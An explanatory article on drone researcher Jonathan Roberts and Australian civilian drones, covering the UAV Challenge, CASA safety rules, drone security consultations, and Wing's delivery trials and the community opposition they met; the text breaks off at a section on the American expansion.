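# Jonathan Roberts on civilian drones: delivery, safety, regulation and misuse

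## Who Jonathan Roberts is and what he has said about drones

Jonathan Roberts is Professor in Robotics at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. He is one of the three inventors of the UAV Challenge, a contest in which teams from around the world sent robotic aircraft to find and help a lost bushwalker. He has commented publicly on civilian drones since at least 2010. His early remarks are mostly about search and rescue, and his later ones are about parcel delivery and what a pilotless aircraft should do when something on it breaks.

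The Australian Privacy Foundation (2014) defined a drone as an aircraft with no human pilot on board. Usually a person on the ground flies it by remote control, though many drones can fly part of a flight under the control of their own computer, and some can fly all of it that way. Engineers and regulators also use several other names for drones, including unmanned aerial vehicle, or UAV, which is where the contest gets its name.

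The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) regulates drones in Australia. When members of parliament asked in February 2014 whether it also looked after privacy, its deputy director, Terry Farquharson, said its concern was "safety and safety alone", according to the transcript of *Roundtable on drones and privacy* (2014), a hearing that the House of Representatives committee on social policy and legal affairs held in Canberra. CASA's standard conditions at that time required pilots to fly by day and keep the drone in view. Flying beyond visual line of sight, where the pilot cannot see the drone directly and relies on a radio link and the aircraft's own instruments and computer, needs special approval in Australia. CASA told the hearing that it had let one operator fly this way to track a bushfire front near Singleton, in New South Wales, but only in airspace that it had closed to every other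 aircraft. Much of what Roberts discusses depends on such flights, because a rescue drone is of little use if it can search only as far as its pilot can see.

### From mining machines to flying robots

According to the Australian Cobotics Centre's staff profile, *Jonathan Roberts*, he took an honours degree in aerospace systems engineering at the University of Southampton in 1991 and stayed for a doctorate (1991 to 1994), during which he worked on computer vision. In 1995 he joined CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. There he first worked on 3,500-tonne draglines (the giant excavators used in open-cut mines), 30-tonne underground haul trucks, and autonomous vehicles for loading explosives. Caterpillar, the equipment maker, commercialised a navigation system for semi-autonomous underground loaders that he and his colleagues had worked on.

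Roberts began working on aircraft soon after. QUT's page *Professor Jonathan Roberts* lists a 2003 paper on a low-cost flight control system for a small autonomous helicopter and a 2005 paper on steering a drone between tall buildings by combining stereo vision with optic flow (the apparent movement of a scene across a camera as the camera moves). He rose to research director of CSIRO's Autonomous Systems Laboratory, where he led more than 45 scientists and engineers by 2013, when he appeared on Robohub's podcast *Outdoor autonomous systems with Jonathan Roberts*. From 2008 to 2013 he was also deputy research director of the Australian Research Centre for Aerospace Automation, a joint venture of CSIRO and QUT.

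In the newspaper article *Space invaders*, Griffith (2013) drew on Roberts to describe Project ResQu, one of the laboratory's drone programmes, which CSIRO ran with QUT and two Boeing companies. Roberts recalled that the first real challenge was to give a small helicopter the GPS coordinates of a farmer's windmill and let it find its own way there around the obstacles. Later flights went over rainforest, where radio contact was too poor for anyone to intervene, so the controller waited at base for contact to resume. Roberts had therefore dealt in practice with the problem of an aircraft that has to cope alone more than a decade before he wrote about it for the public.

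He moved to QUT in 2014, according to the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *Jonathan Roberts*, and most of his posts since then have had little to do with flight. He co-founded a medical robotics team and now directs the Australian Cobotics Centre, which studies robots that work alongside people in manufacturing. The most recent flight paper on QUT's selected list dates from 2011. He has first-hand knowledge of flying robots, but drones are no longer his main research area.

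### The UAV Challenge

The UAV Challenge grew out of a 2005 workshop on the future of drones in the Asia-Pacific region. Its organisers credit the idea to Rod Walker of QUT, who has since died, and to Roberts and George Curran, both then at CSIRO. Armed forces already used drones widely, and the three wanted to bring them into ordinary civilian use. They set up a high-school event to interest students in the industry and an open event with a task that looked nearly impossible, which they thought would force teams to solve the technical problems holding civilian drones back. The organisers chose saving lives as the demonstration and wanted solutions cheap enough for hobbyists and students to build.

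The open event first ran in 2007 at Kingaroy, a country town in Queensland. Under the UAV Challenge rules, each team first submitted a short technical report on its design and safety considerations, then a longer one with its operating and safety procedures and a video of a flight, and finally a record of at least five hours of autonomous flying. Teams that passed could take off from Kingaroy airport and send their aircraft along a fixed lane to a search area at least two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) on each side and up to five nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) from the airfield. If the aircraft strayed outside the lane or the area, the team had to end the flight. The team had to find Outback Joe, a mannequin posed as a resting man, in the search area and give the judges his GPS position. If that position was accurate to within 100 metres, the judges approved the drop of a bottle holding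 500 millilitres of water, after which the aircraft had to return. Teams had 60 minutes to complete the mission, and CSIRO points out that the search took place well beyond the operators' line of sight.

For years, no team succeeded. In the first two years, none got an aircraft off the ground. In 2010, a team from the University of North Dakota located Joe but released its bottle too early, according to CSIRO's *Flying robots on the up and up* (2010).

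The 2012 contest brought another near miss, which Roberts explained at length in an interview that Gartner (2012) published for CSIRO, *UAV finds (and nearly saves) Outback Joe*. About 70 teams had entered and four took off. One of them, CanberraUAV, was a group of amateurs, hobbyists and open-source programmers. They had worked out that blue is rare in the Australian bush and that Joe wore blue jeans. The onboard computer used the aircraft's height to estimate how large the jeans should appear in the camera image. It picked out blue objects of about that size, then checked each one for an adjacent patch of yellow or orange, which would be his shirt. After 35 or 40 minutes, small pictures of Joe appeared on the ground station's screen, but the bottle had already come loose about ten minutes into the flight, damaging the aircraft as it fell off. Of the other three aircraft, one returned with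 a camera that had not worked and two crashed.

CSIRO presented the automatic detection as a probable world first for a non-military drone, and it was a real advance on having a person watch a video feed. However, the rules had described the target's clothes in advance. A missing walker in a green jacket would have been harder to find, and the method as Roberts explained it had no way of dealing with that.

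Success came in September 2014. The results that the UAV Challenge (2014) published credit four teams with completing the mission, and they include a fifth that came close:

| Place | Team | Drop distance from Joe | Time | Position estimates given | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CanberraUAV (Australia) | 2.6 m | 41 min | 1 | 132.5 |
| 2 | Robota (USA) | 44.0 m | 50 min | 1 | 114.3 |
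| 3 | SFWA (Australia) | 23.6 m | 50 min | 3 | 113.5 |
| 4 | Team Thunder (Australia) | 68.0 m | 34 min | 1 | 111.0 |
| 5 | VAMUdeS (Canada) | 116.0 m | 47 min | 2 | 67.5 |

CanberraUAV won the A$50,000 prize. The Canadian team's bottle landed 16 metres outside the 100-metre limit. The degree of automation varied from team to team. In 2012 Roberts had hoped for a flight with "no-one doing anything in between" take-off and return, and Australian Aviation's *Canberra team wins UAV challenge* (2014) listed fully automated take-off and landing among the requirements. However, according to sUAS News' *Outback Challenge 2014*, SFWA landed its aircraft manually by remote control. The challenge was also designed to involve people, because judges made a check before each drop.

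Roberts, Frousheger and colleagues (2016), in *How the Outback challenge was won*, counted more than 350 teams and 2,000 team members over the six events, and concluded that the successful teams had shown a cost-effective robot aircraft could find and save a lost bushwalker. That conclusion is fair for the conditions at Kingaroy. The evidence for a wider effect on the industry comes largely from CSIRO, which co-organised the contest and so has a stake in the answer, but its examples are specific. A Brisbane company, RFDesign, developed a long-range radio modem because nothing on the market met the contest's requirements, and has since sold the product line around the world. Developers of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that more than a million aircraft now use, wrote many of its safety features to satisfy the contest's rules. In a 2015 paper listed in UAV Challenge's *Publications*, safety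 researchers Reece Clothier, Brendan Williams and Neale Fulton used the Outback Joe mission as a worked example for a safety case template (a safety case is the documented argument an operator gives a regulator that a flight is acceptably safe). The contest did not test flight over suburbs, and because Joe lay in open country, it hardly raised the question of whom a falling aircraft might hit.

After 2014 the organisers set a harder contest, Medical Express, in which the aircraft had to fly at least ten kilometres, land near Joe among obstacles, wait for him to load a blood sample and carry it back. CanberraUAV came first in 2016 and retrieved a sample, according to the UAV Challenge site. The site's page for the 2018 event explains that the organisers pushed teams towards full autonomy because the technical committee believed drones would not regularly save lives without more autonomy. The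 last event was a high-school contest in October 2019. The pandemic stopped the 2020 and 2021 events, and around 2022 the organisers closed the series, saying that their priorities had shifted and they no longer had the capacity to run it. They added that tasks which had once stretched the teams were now routine.

### His public comments, in order

Roberts writes often for The Conversation, a website on which academics write for the general public, and on many subjects besides drones, so there may be pieces missing from this list. The items with a confirmed byline, quotation or attributed account are these:

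- September 2010, as head judge after the North Dakota near miss: he called it the best year so far and praised the teams' "exceptional" level of safety.
- October 2012, when CSIRO's interviewer asked about paparazzi with drones: he replied that any new technology can serve good or bad ends, and that this one needed regulation and a culture of correct use.
- July 2013, in Griffith's article on Project ResQu: he described helicopters that photograph invasive weeds from just above the rainforest canopy, where a crewed flight would be dangerous.
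- October 2014, after CanberraUAV's win: he told Australian Aviation that the hobbyists' success gave hope that emergency services and volunteers could one day use very cheap aircraft widely.
- February 2015, at the launch of Medical Express: Unmanned Systems Technology (2015) reported that he expected no winner in the first year, since saving Joe the first time had taken eight.
- October 2022, in The Conversation, while the delivery company Wing was flying to Australian suburbs: Roberts argued that drones carrying emergency medicine probably already had a social licence, meaning public acceptance that no authority issues, whereas for coffee or toothpaste the matter could go either way.
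- December 2022: the Guardian published a long interview with him on civilian drones.
- June 2026, after almost 90 drones fell into Darling Harbour during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival: he and Luis Mejias, a QUT specialist in autonomous aircraft, argued in an article that Aerospace Testing International reprinted that an emergency landing is something to plan for throughout a flight.

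The Urban Developer, a property news site, republished the October 2022 article that November under a new title. Roberts also spoke about the contest on several other occasions. These included a conference talk in May 2017, which the UAV Challenge announced in *Australia & New Zealand Search & Rescue Conference 2017* (2017), and a radio interview in September 2018, 2SER's *Drones to the Rescue in Global Challenge*. He and Mejias had appeared as witnesses in the same session of the 2014 parliamentary hearing on drones and privacy.

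Both 2022 items date from when Australians could watch suburban drone delivery in operation. They no longer can, because Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ended its Australian service on 16 January 2026 (Nelson, 2026, *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*).

### What his background equips him to judge

Roberts speaks about how drones fly, navigate and fail as an engineer who has built them and as a head judge who spent years watching other people's aircraft succeed and crash. His technical forecasts from that period were, if anything, cautious. In 2012 he thought a drone might fetch a blood sample from a farmer in "maybe five or six" years. CanberraUAV retrieved one from Joe in four, though as an organiser Roberts had some influence over when anyone would try.

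Roberts is less of an authority on the economics of drones. QUT lists his research fields as electrical, manufacturing and aerospace engineering, and when he described drones as cheap in 2014, he meant the price of an aircraft. A delivery company would also have to pay for labour, and CanberraUAV's manager said that the win had taken his team of hobbyists three and a half years. Roberts's profiles don't show research in law or public opinion either. He seems aware of this, since he began the sentence in which he called the social licence for coffee deliveries "up for grabs" with "I think". That sentence is best read as an informed observer's opinion rather than a survey finding.

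He also has ties to the industry and the regulator he comments on. He helped found a contest whose stated aims included developing the drone industry. Its sponsors included Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the regulator, CASA, which the organisers thanked for its "forward thinking and trust". This gave him a close view of how CASA works, but it also means he doesn't assess it as an outsider.

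## Safety rules, airports and deliberate misuse

Roberts explained why he trusted regulated drones in an October 2022 article for The Conversation. He wrote that Australia was one of the first countries to regulate drones, and that CASA has strict rules, such as bans on flying close to an airport or directly over people. He added that commercial operators have no interest in flying unsafely because "it would be bad for business". Two months later, he told the Guardian that he was confident commercial drones were safe.

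Roberts's account of the law is broadly right, but both bans he chose as examples have large exceptions, and suburban delivery depended on one of them.

### What the rules allow

Australia's drone rules are in Part 101 of the Civil Aviation Safety Regulations, which it adopted in 2002, when very few people flew drones commercially. Under the standard conditions, a pilot must keep the drone in sight and below 120 metres, fly only one at a time, stay at least 30 metres from anyone not involved in the flight, and avoid populous areas. CASA can approve exceptions, so professional operators may work under different limits. Amendments in 2016 exempted many operators of light drones from formal training. After a Senate inquiry, the government tightened the rules in 2019 with registration requirements and a short online course and test.

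The 250-gram and 5.5-kilometre airport limits that applied in 2022 still apply. According to CASA's *Flying near airports*, updated on 30 October 2026, a drone weighing more than 250 grams must stay at least 5.5 kilometres from a controlled airport (generally one with a control tower). It must also stay out of each runway's approach and departure path, which extends up to 7 kilometres, and fly no higher than 90 metres for the next 1.5 kilometres along that path. Lighter drones may fly within the 5.5 kilometres at up to 45 metres if they stay outside the airport boundary and the flight paths and don't endanger aircraft.

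The rule is much looser at the many Australian airports that have no tower. A pilot may fly a drone within 5.5 kilometres of such an airport, even in the approach path, until the pilot becomes aware of an aircraft. The pilot must then keep the drone on the ground or, if it is already flying, move it out of the way and land as soon as possible. Roberts's statement that you cannot fly close to an airport is therefore true of Sydney or Brisbane but not of many country airfields.

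Operators can also get permission to fly over people, and CASA's *Proposed RPA and model aircraft operations over or near people* (2026) explains how (RPA, for remotely piloted aircraft, is CASA's term for a drone). The operator writes down its practices and procedures, applies and pays a fee, and a CASA inspector assesses the application. Since early 2024, certified operators have had three ways to get approval. They can show that the drone is unlikely to cause serious harm if it hits someone, that the people nearby are taking part in the activity and have given informed consent, or that a structured risk assessment supports the flight.

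CASA gave Wing its own exemptions in 2023, one for Canberra and one for Logan, and replaced them in March 2024 with a single instrument, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operation Near People and Over Populous Areas* (2024). This let Wing's aircraft fly within 30 metres of uninvolved people, and over populous areas, in operating areas CASA had approved. Wing had to tell CASA where it launched and recovered its aircraft. It also had to compile a monthly record of incidents and accidents, with their causes and the corrective actions, and keep each record for seven years. The instrument did not require Wing to publish these records. Wing left before the exemption expired on 31 July 2026.

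A delivery company also needs approvals from other authorities. The Australian Government's *Drone deliveries* lists planning authorities among them, and the company must obtain a noise approval before it starts. The safety case it prepares for CASA includes information about its drones' reliability, according to CASA's *Drone delivery services*. A licensed pilot must always be in charge.

The safety of people under Wing's flight paths therefore depended on how well Wing had made its safety case and how well CASA had judged it, not on the ban that Roberts cited. That can still be a good reason for confidence, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a ban, because judging a safety case takes the operator's reliability data and some engineering knowledge. Roberts did not claim that licensed operators never crash, and his article mentions a delivery drone that had recently hit power lines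 in Logan and left thousands without electricity.

CASA has since been trying to make approvals easier to get. On 15 October 2025, it began a 12-month trial of four new ways to get approval for flights beyond visual line of sight, open to certified operators of drones weighing 25 kilograms or less (CASA, 2025). In April 2026, it proposed letting licensed pilots fly drones of 250 grams or less within 30 metres of people without CASA's approval, though not at major events. It also proposed dropping the approval requirement where a building, a stationary vehicle or another barrier protects the people nearby.

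CASA's *Summary of consultation on Proposed RPAS operations over or near people* (2026) reports 185 responses. Of these, 118 agreed that the proposal for light drones properly addressed the safety risks, 38 agreed subject to changes, and 20 disagreed. Most respondents flew drones, and only nine described themselves as members of the general public. In August 2026 CASA announced that the feedback would inform further policy work, so the proposal had not yet changed the rules.

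### Keeping crewed and uncrewed aircraft apart

Regulators have mostly prevented collisions by keeping drones and crewed aircraft apart. Roberts also worked on the alternative, letting them share the sky and giving them the means to avoid each other. This was the aim of Smart Skies, a three-year project by Boeing and the Australian Research Centre for Aerospace Automation, where he was deputy research director. CSIRO's *Smart Skies* (2016) gives the project's budget as $10 million.

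The pilot of a crewed aircraft must look out for other aircraft and avoid them. A drone has nobody on board to do this, and in *The Smart Skies Project* (2011), Clothier, Baumeister and colleagues, including Roberts, called the lack of an equivalent the most significant technical obstacle to flying drones alongside crewed aircraft. The project concentrated on Class G airspace, where air traffic controllers do not separate aircraft, radar coverage is often poor and many aircraft carry no transponder to report their position.

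The project included a portable radar station that a drone team could take to a bushfire or a search. In preliminary tests in 2010, it tracked a Cessna 172, a four-seat light aircraft, at up to 15 nautical miles (28 kilometres) when there was little else around to interfere, but consistent tracking usually began at closer range.

The second part was a camera system for the drone itself. An aircraft on a collision course is hard to spot because it stays at nearly the same point in the view and looks like a faint dot. The software first picked out small points that differed from their background, which produced many false alarms, and then compared successive images to find the real target. In December 2009 the team recorded video from two small drones in nine kinds of encounter. When the researchers later ran the software on the recordings, it detected the other drone at up to 875 metres. Two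 light aircraft closing at 200 knots would cover that distance in less than nine seconds, although a full-sized aircraft should be visible from farther away. The researchers next planned to connect the system to the autopilot of a Cessna and fly it towards another, on paths that would keep the two safely apart even if the software failed.

To help a small robotic helicopter avoid trees, buildings and power lines, the team fitted it with a laser scanner with a range of about 30 metres and a pair of cameras that estimated distance by comparing their two views. The computer combined the readings into a three-dimensional map and searched it for the shortest clear path.

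The last part was an automated system for keeping aircraft apart when a data network connected them. Reece Clothier, the paper's lead author, told FlightGlobal in *UAV airspace sharing moves forward* that the system had handled far more complicated situations in flight tests at Kingaroy than the team had expected. In 2010 the researchers demonstrated all these technologies together. CSIRO said the demonstration involved up to 50 aircraft, some of them simulated.

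Roberts's confidence draws on direct work on collision risk. Smart Skies, however, dealt with operators who want to avoid each other. The radar and cameras could detect an aircraft that was not transmitting its position, but the separation system could manage only aircraft on its network. None of these tests involved a pilot who ignored instructions or meant to get in the way.

### Flyers with no business to lose

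Roberts's point about incentives has the same limit, because Wing had a certificate and customers to lose, while someone who flies a drone for fun has much less at stake. The authorities may not know who that person is. Under the present rules, only people who use drones commercially have to register them, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Drones Security Public Consultation Paper* (2026).

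Some of these flyers are careless or don't know the rules, and CASA has reported a rise in non-compliance around Bankstown Airport in Sydney. Others intend to break the law. In July 2020, prison officers in the Hunter Region of New South Wales stopped an attempt to deliver contraband to a jail by drone. In March, InDaily Queensland's *Australia warned to act fast on drone terror threat* (2026) reported a Lowy Institute paper's warning that governments were unprepared for terrorist attacks with drones. The prospect of losing business does not deter people like these.

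In his known remarks on airports, Roberts mentions only the rule against flying near them. His 2012 reply about paparazzi is the closest he has come to discussing misuse.

In the best-known airport case, reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport, Britain's second busiest, in December 2018. Shortly afterwards, drone researcher Anna Jackman wrote in The Conversation that two drones had flown into the runway area and that the airport had reopened with a limited service after a 36-hour interruption. On one of the affected days alone, she wrote, more than 110,000 passengers had been due to leave on 760 flights. A senior Sussex Police detective soon said publicly that there might never have been a drone. The police then attributed his remark to poor communication, and their investigation ended without charges.

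The Gatwick incident is therefore weak evidence of what a hostile drone pilot can do, because nobody has established that there was one. It is better evidence of the limits of licensing, because the airport had no operator to call once it believed an unknown drone was nearby. Shooting at a drone would also have been risky, as Jackman pointed out, because stray bullets and falling wreckage are dangerous. Australia's Department of Home Affairs describes the incident as a "significant catalyst" for strengthening the country's drone safety rules.

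### The 2026 security consultation

When respondents to CASA's 2026 consultation raised malicious drone flying, CASA replied that its remit covers only aviation safety, not criminal law. The Department of Home Affairs has therefore taken up the issue with the infrastructure department.

In its April 2026 consultation paper, the department concedes that Australia's drone rules were developed around aviation safety and don't support an effective response to security threats. It adds that many sensitive sites fall outside the existing restrictions. Griffin (2026) called the current model useful but made much the same criticism of it in *Proposed approaches to Australia's drone security*, a submission from the consultancy Uncrewed Approvals.

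The department asked for views on several changes:

- registration or electronic identification for more drones than the commercial ones
- permanent no-fly zones, conditional zones and zones with extra monitoring, around places such as prisons, hospitals and energy sites
- penalties that rise from a warning for an honest mistake to prison for the most serious offences
- wider powers for authorised agencies to detect and stop drones

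The first three would probably help most with careless flyers, who may not know the rules and have little reason to hide. People who intend harm are less likely to register or to respect a zone, so the fourth matters more for them. But equipment that interferes with a drone's radio signals can also disrupt mobile phones, satellite navigation and the systems of passing aircraft, so the department wants only trained and authorised operators to use it.

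Submissions to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed approaches to Australia's drone security* (2026) closed on 25 May 2026, and no decision appears to have followed by early December. The government has committed to new legislation by 2030, so the gap could remain for several more years.

### Harms that aviation law leaves out

The Home Affairs paper acknowledges that people worry about privacy and noise but puts both outside its scope. A broader legal criticism of Australia's drone laws is that their focus on safety sidelines other harms. The law treats a drone as a kind of aircraft, and in aviation law safety means preventing injury to people and damage to property. A drone can meet that standard while hovering over a back garden with a camera or disturbing wildlife with its noise.

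The purpose of a flight also makes little difference under the rules. If the aircraft and the route are the same, a delivery of doughnuts poses the same safety risk as a delivery of medicine, and the law compares them only by that risk. The approval system can even favour delivery companies over emergency services. A company can describe its planned flights in an application, but police and fire services can't predict where they will have to fly, and Wing obtained broader exemptions than state police forces did. Critics add that the emphasis on safety narrows public debate by drawing attention away from whether people want drones overhead at all.

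The criticism is most convincing on privacy. The federal Privacy Act generally does not cover individuals acting in a private capacity, so it offers little protection against a neighbour with a drone. Three months before Roberts's article, *QUT calls for stricter laws around personal drone use* (Australian Aviation, July 2022) reported the views of Julie-Anne Tarr, a professor in his university's faculty of business and law. She considered Australians' protection against drone intrusions on their privacy limited and wanted governments to act.

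The outlook is better for noise, because delivery companies need a separate approval. CASA does not regulate drone noise, but it required quieter drones as a condition of approving delivery operators. Its remit should arguably stay narrow, because expertise in air safety does not qualify anyone to decide whether delivering a cup of coffee is worth the disturbance. But no other authority is responsible for weighing all these harms against the benefits.

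Besides safety, Roberts's October 2022 article listed damage to infrastructure, unwanted noise, visual pollution and "a perceived issue around privacy" among the problems of flying drones around people. The word "perceived" makes the privacy problem sound milder than Tarr considered it. Roberts expected public acceptance to decide whether drone delivery spread, and he did not suggest changing the law to deal with these problems.

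## Where drone delivery could work and whether people would accept it

In 2022, an Australian living within 7 kilometres of one of Wing's bases could order a coffee through an app and have a drone bring it. Staff packed the order and attached it to the drone, which weighed about 5 kilograms and could carry about 1 kilogram. The drone flew itself under a pilot's supervision, cruising 40 to 60 metres above the ground at up to 110 kilometres an hour. At the customer's house it lowered the parcel on a line from about 7 metres, released it and flew back.

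Wing's deliveries were quick. In Logan, the Queensland city that became its busiest site, they took 10 minutes on average and the fastest took 2 minutes 47 seconds, according to Monash University's *AI in the Street*, a project on life under the drones there. Deliveries in an earlier Canberra trial averaged 7 minutes 36 seconds, including only about three minutes of flying, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *The unique noise of drones*.

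Roberts accepted that the trials had been a technical success. In his October 2022 article for The Conversation, he wrote that whether drone delivery could spread beyond a handful of places depends on the circumstances.

### From safe routes to social licence

Roberts said operators plan routes over unpopulated land and serve low-density areas, especially newer suburbs on the urban fringe, because a drone that comes down unexpectedly there is less likely to hit anyone. He thought this explained why Wing had chosen outer Canberra and south-east Queensland.

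City centres are much harder to serve, because drones would have to fly above streets full of pedestrians and apartment blocks have no back gardens where a parcel could be lowered. Roberts wrote that the roof might work if the building were set up for it. A distribution centre might also have to manage hundreds of drones at once. He considered delivery to dense areas very unlikely in the medium term, though feasible if demand were high and companies made the right investments.

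Even a feasible service eventually has to pay for itself. Roberts mentioned this condition but did not examine it, and the Australian trials are a poor guide to whether drone delivery could meet it. *Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) reports that Wing covered the whole cost of delivery and customers paid only the shop's normal price, so the order numbers don't show how many people would have paid for delivery.

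Roberts thought social licence was the more critical issue in the near term, because public acceptance often decides whether a new technology spreads. He wrote that people weigh a technology's benefits against its drawbacks, and that their judgement can change. Japan had a social licence for nuclear power and lost it, he wrote, while Australia has none but could gain one. He also wrote that most people now seem comfortable carrying smartphones that track them all day, because they believe the benefits are worth it.

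The same trade-off explains why Roberts separated emergency medicine from coffee and toothpaste. Most people under the flight path would put up with the noise and a small risk when a delivery might save a life, but they would have no such reason to do so for a stranger's coffee.

Nuclear power is the better of his two comparisons. Smartphone owners trade their own privacy for the phone's benefits, and they can leave it at home. People who live under a delivery route can't opt out of the flights, even if they never order anything.

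### The Bonython campaign

Wing's first suburban trial ran from July 2018 to February 2019 in Bonython, a Canberra suburb of about 4,000 people. Only 164 of them, about 4 per cent, could order deliveries, so the benefits and the nuisance were divided very unequally.

Within a month, residents had formed a group called Bonython Against Drones. They complained mainly about noise, but also about the effects on privacy, safety, pets and birds. Volunteers knocked on doors, lobbied politicians and filed freedom of information requests. In November 2018 a member of the local parliament lodged their petition, signed by 1,043 residents, to stop the trial.

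The two sides disagreed about how unpopular the drones were. The group found that 80 per cent of the residents it spoke to opposed the trial, whereas Wing said only 40 per cent of the feedback it received was negative. Neither figure comes from a representative survey. People collecting signatures against a trial are likely to hear from those who agree with them, and a company hears only from those who contact it. The petition is firmer evidence, because roughly a quarter of the suburb signed it.

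Zenz and Powles openly sympathise with the campaigners, but they base much of their account on 1,119 pages of government documents that residents obtained. Six months before the trial, officials of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra, had listed 15 risks, including noise, privacy and harm to wildlife. They marked each as the responsibility of the territory, either alone or with federal authorities. By February 2019 the ACT government was presenting its role as little more than licensing land to Wing. When one resident complained about noise, CASA took six weeks to reply that it didn't handle noise, then sent the complaint back to the ACT government.

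The territory's parliament had ordered an inquiry in November 2018. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into drone delivery systems in the ACT* page lists submissions from Wing, CASA, many individual residents, two dog-training clubs and an equestrian association. Much of the questioning was about who was supposed to police the noise. Officials from Airservices Australia said it monitored aircraft noise only within about five kilometres of an airport, according to The Canberra Times' *So no one is responsible drone noise questions linger*.

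The committee made four modest recommendations in July 2019. One was that the government put more information about Wing on a website, and barnoldlaw (2019) reproduced that recommendation in full in *Wings*. Another was an independent study of wildlife before and after drone deliveries began, which had still not appeared when Zenz and Powles wrote.

A letter from the committee had more effect. Residents had argued that the federal infrastructure department was misreading its own aircraft noise regulations. The committee asked the minister about this, and its chair told the ACT Legislative Assembly (2019) that the minister and the department had admitted their mistake. The regulations did cover drones. The department began reviewing how it should apply them, and as a result delivery companies now need a noise approval. Roberts wrote about social licence mainly as deciding whether a technology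 is adopted, but in Canberra public opposition also changed the terms on which companies could operate.

It is less clear that the campaign drove Wing out of Bonython. Powles and Smith (2022) wrote in *When it comes to delivery drones, the government is selling us a pipe dream* that Wing had to stop there after extensive protest. Wing finished a few weeks before its land licence ran out, but it has never conceded that the protests were the reason. By early April 2019 it was delivering in Gungahlin, in the north of the city, where it stayed for more than four years.

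### Why decibels don't settle the argument

Roberts told the Guardian in December 2022 that people accept delivery drone noise less than leaf blower noise, even though the drone is quieter in decibels. Wing had offered an explanation in 2019, describing the sound as "a new noise that human ears aren't used to hearing", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wing officially launches Australian drone delivery service*. The ACT government, relying entirely on Wing's own measurements, told the inquiry that the drones were no louder than other suburban sounds such as lawnmowers.

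Such comparisons cover a single flight, but residents also complained about how often drones flew. Powles and Smith reported that people in Logan were unsettled by neighbours receiving up to eight deliveries an hour. A common way to measure noise over a day is to average its sound energy. On that measure, ten times as many equally loud flights add 10 decibels, so a growing service can easily cancel out the benefit of a quieter drone. The inquiry's chair asked Nev Sheather, who convened Bonython Against Drones, whether residents would support the service if Wing and the authorities dealt with noise, privacy and safety. Sheather said no, because Wing planned so many more flights.

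This complicates Roberts's first step. Fringe suburbs are the safest places to fly because they have few people and plenty of open ground, but for the same reasons they tend to be quiet, so drone noise may stand out most there. The Bonython group said it wanted to protect "the peace and quiet" of its suburb.

Some objections would remain even if drones were silent. In the Monash project, Maz, a small-business owner in Logan, said that local firms had been "just guinea pigs". In her account, they helped Wing prove that the service worked, and then Wing dropped them for the supermarket chain Coles and the delivery app DoorDash. *Privatising the sky*, an article that Roberts's piece links to, raises the concern that delivery networks would give a layer of shared airspace to Alphabet and other companies. Roberts's list of problems included neither complaint.

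No organised campaign like Bonython's formed in Logan. Zenz and Powles warn against reading that as approval, because Bonython Against Drones depended on a few people with unusual skills, including a retired expert in aviation law. Their warning is fair, but the lack of protest isn't evidence of hidden opposition either. Wing operated in Logan for years, and no one established whether most residents wanted it there.

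### Emissions and the value of a delivery

Roberts told the Guardian that a drone was better than a diesel truck on emissions, but not better than an electric truck running on renewable power. The comparison makes sense only if the drone replaces a trip by road. If a customer would otherwise have made coffee at home, ordering it by drone adds a flight and a disposable cup. Zenz and Powles point out that nobody had tested whether drone deliveries replace road trips.

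Powles and Smith argued more broadly that looking only at the last leg of a delivery ignores the emissions from extra warehouses, powering the drones and single-use packaging. They didn't estimate total emissions themselves, so they showed only that the environmental benefit is unproven.

Draft federal guidelines in 2022 put the economic benefit of drones at A$14.5 billion over 20 years. Powles and Smith traced the figure to a consultant's report that covered many uses of drones, including military and industrial ones, and valued food delivery at only A$0.26 billion. The Australian Government's *Drone delivery guidelines* page now lists projected savings of $320 million to $525 million by 2040 from parcel, food and medical deliveries combined. This newer figure is specific to deliveries, but it measures savings rather than economic growth.

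Roberts and these critics largely agree on medical deliveries. Powles and Smith wrote that people could support Swoop Aero, which delivered medical supplies in regional areas, without having to tolerate drones delivering junk food to their neighbours. Even the Bonython campaigners said they weren't against drones in general. Zenz and Powles also cite research in which people accepted drones more readily when they considered the use valuable to society.

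However, most of what Wing carried was not emergency medicine. In Bonython, food and coffee were the most popular orders, and the most popular non-food items were over-the-counter goods from the chemist. Wing's marketing blurred the distinction by promoting baby paracetamol for a sick child alongside a morning flat white. Emergencies are also rare, so people who support an occasional urgent flight may not accept the steady traffic that a retail delivery service needs.

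### Wing's years in Australia

Wing began its Australian trials in July 2017 at Googong in New South Wales and moved that September to Royalla, near the ACT border. It then operated in Bonython and Gungahlin. In Queensland, it opened in Logan in September 2019, on the Gold Coast in October 2022 and in Ipswich in April 2023. It later served Melbourne's eastern suburbs.

The service grew but remained small. Wing made 120,000 deliveries in nine months of 2022, about 440 a day. In 2023 its then general manager, Simon Rossi, put the Australian figure at around 1,000 a day, as Nelson reported. Four years earlier Wing had estimated there could be 11,000 drone deliveries a day by 2030 in the ACT alone, according to The Canberra Times' *How Canberra became the drone capital*. Instead, it announced in August 2023 that it was leaving the territory. It said it now worked from large shopping centres instead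 of its own warehouses and couldn't find a suitable centre in Canberra.

The rest of the Australian service ended in January 2026. Nelson dates the end of Wing's partnership with DoorDash to 16 January, while DoorDash's *Drone Delivery* help page gives 19 January as the day the service stopped. According to both, Wing stopped because it wanted to concentrate on growing demand in the United States. Wing kept some staff in Australia to support its work elsewhere.

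Wing's explanation for leaving Australia is plausible, given how fast it was expanding in America, and no evidence has emerged that complaints forced it out. The explanation isn't conclusive, because a company has little reason to announce that the public disliked its product. Wing's spokesperson also could not confirm recent Australian delivery figures, so it is hard to tell whether demand had weakened. The exit is therefore not evidence that drone delivery lost its social licence in Australia. It fits better with the business case, the condition that Roberts passed over quickly, because a company with limited resources will go where it expects the best return.

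### The American expansion

Roberts also forecast in 2022 that drone delivery would remain marginal. It has nearly disappeared in Australia, but his forecast fits the United States less clearly.

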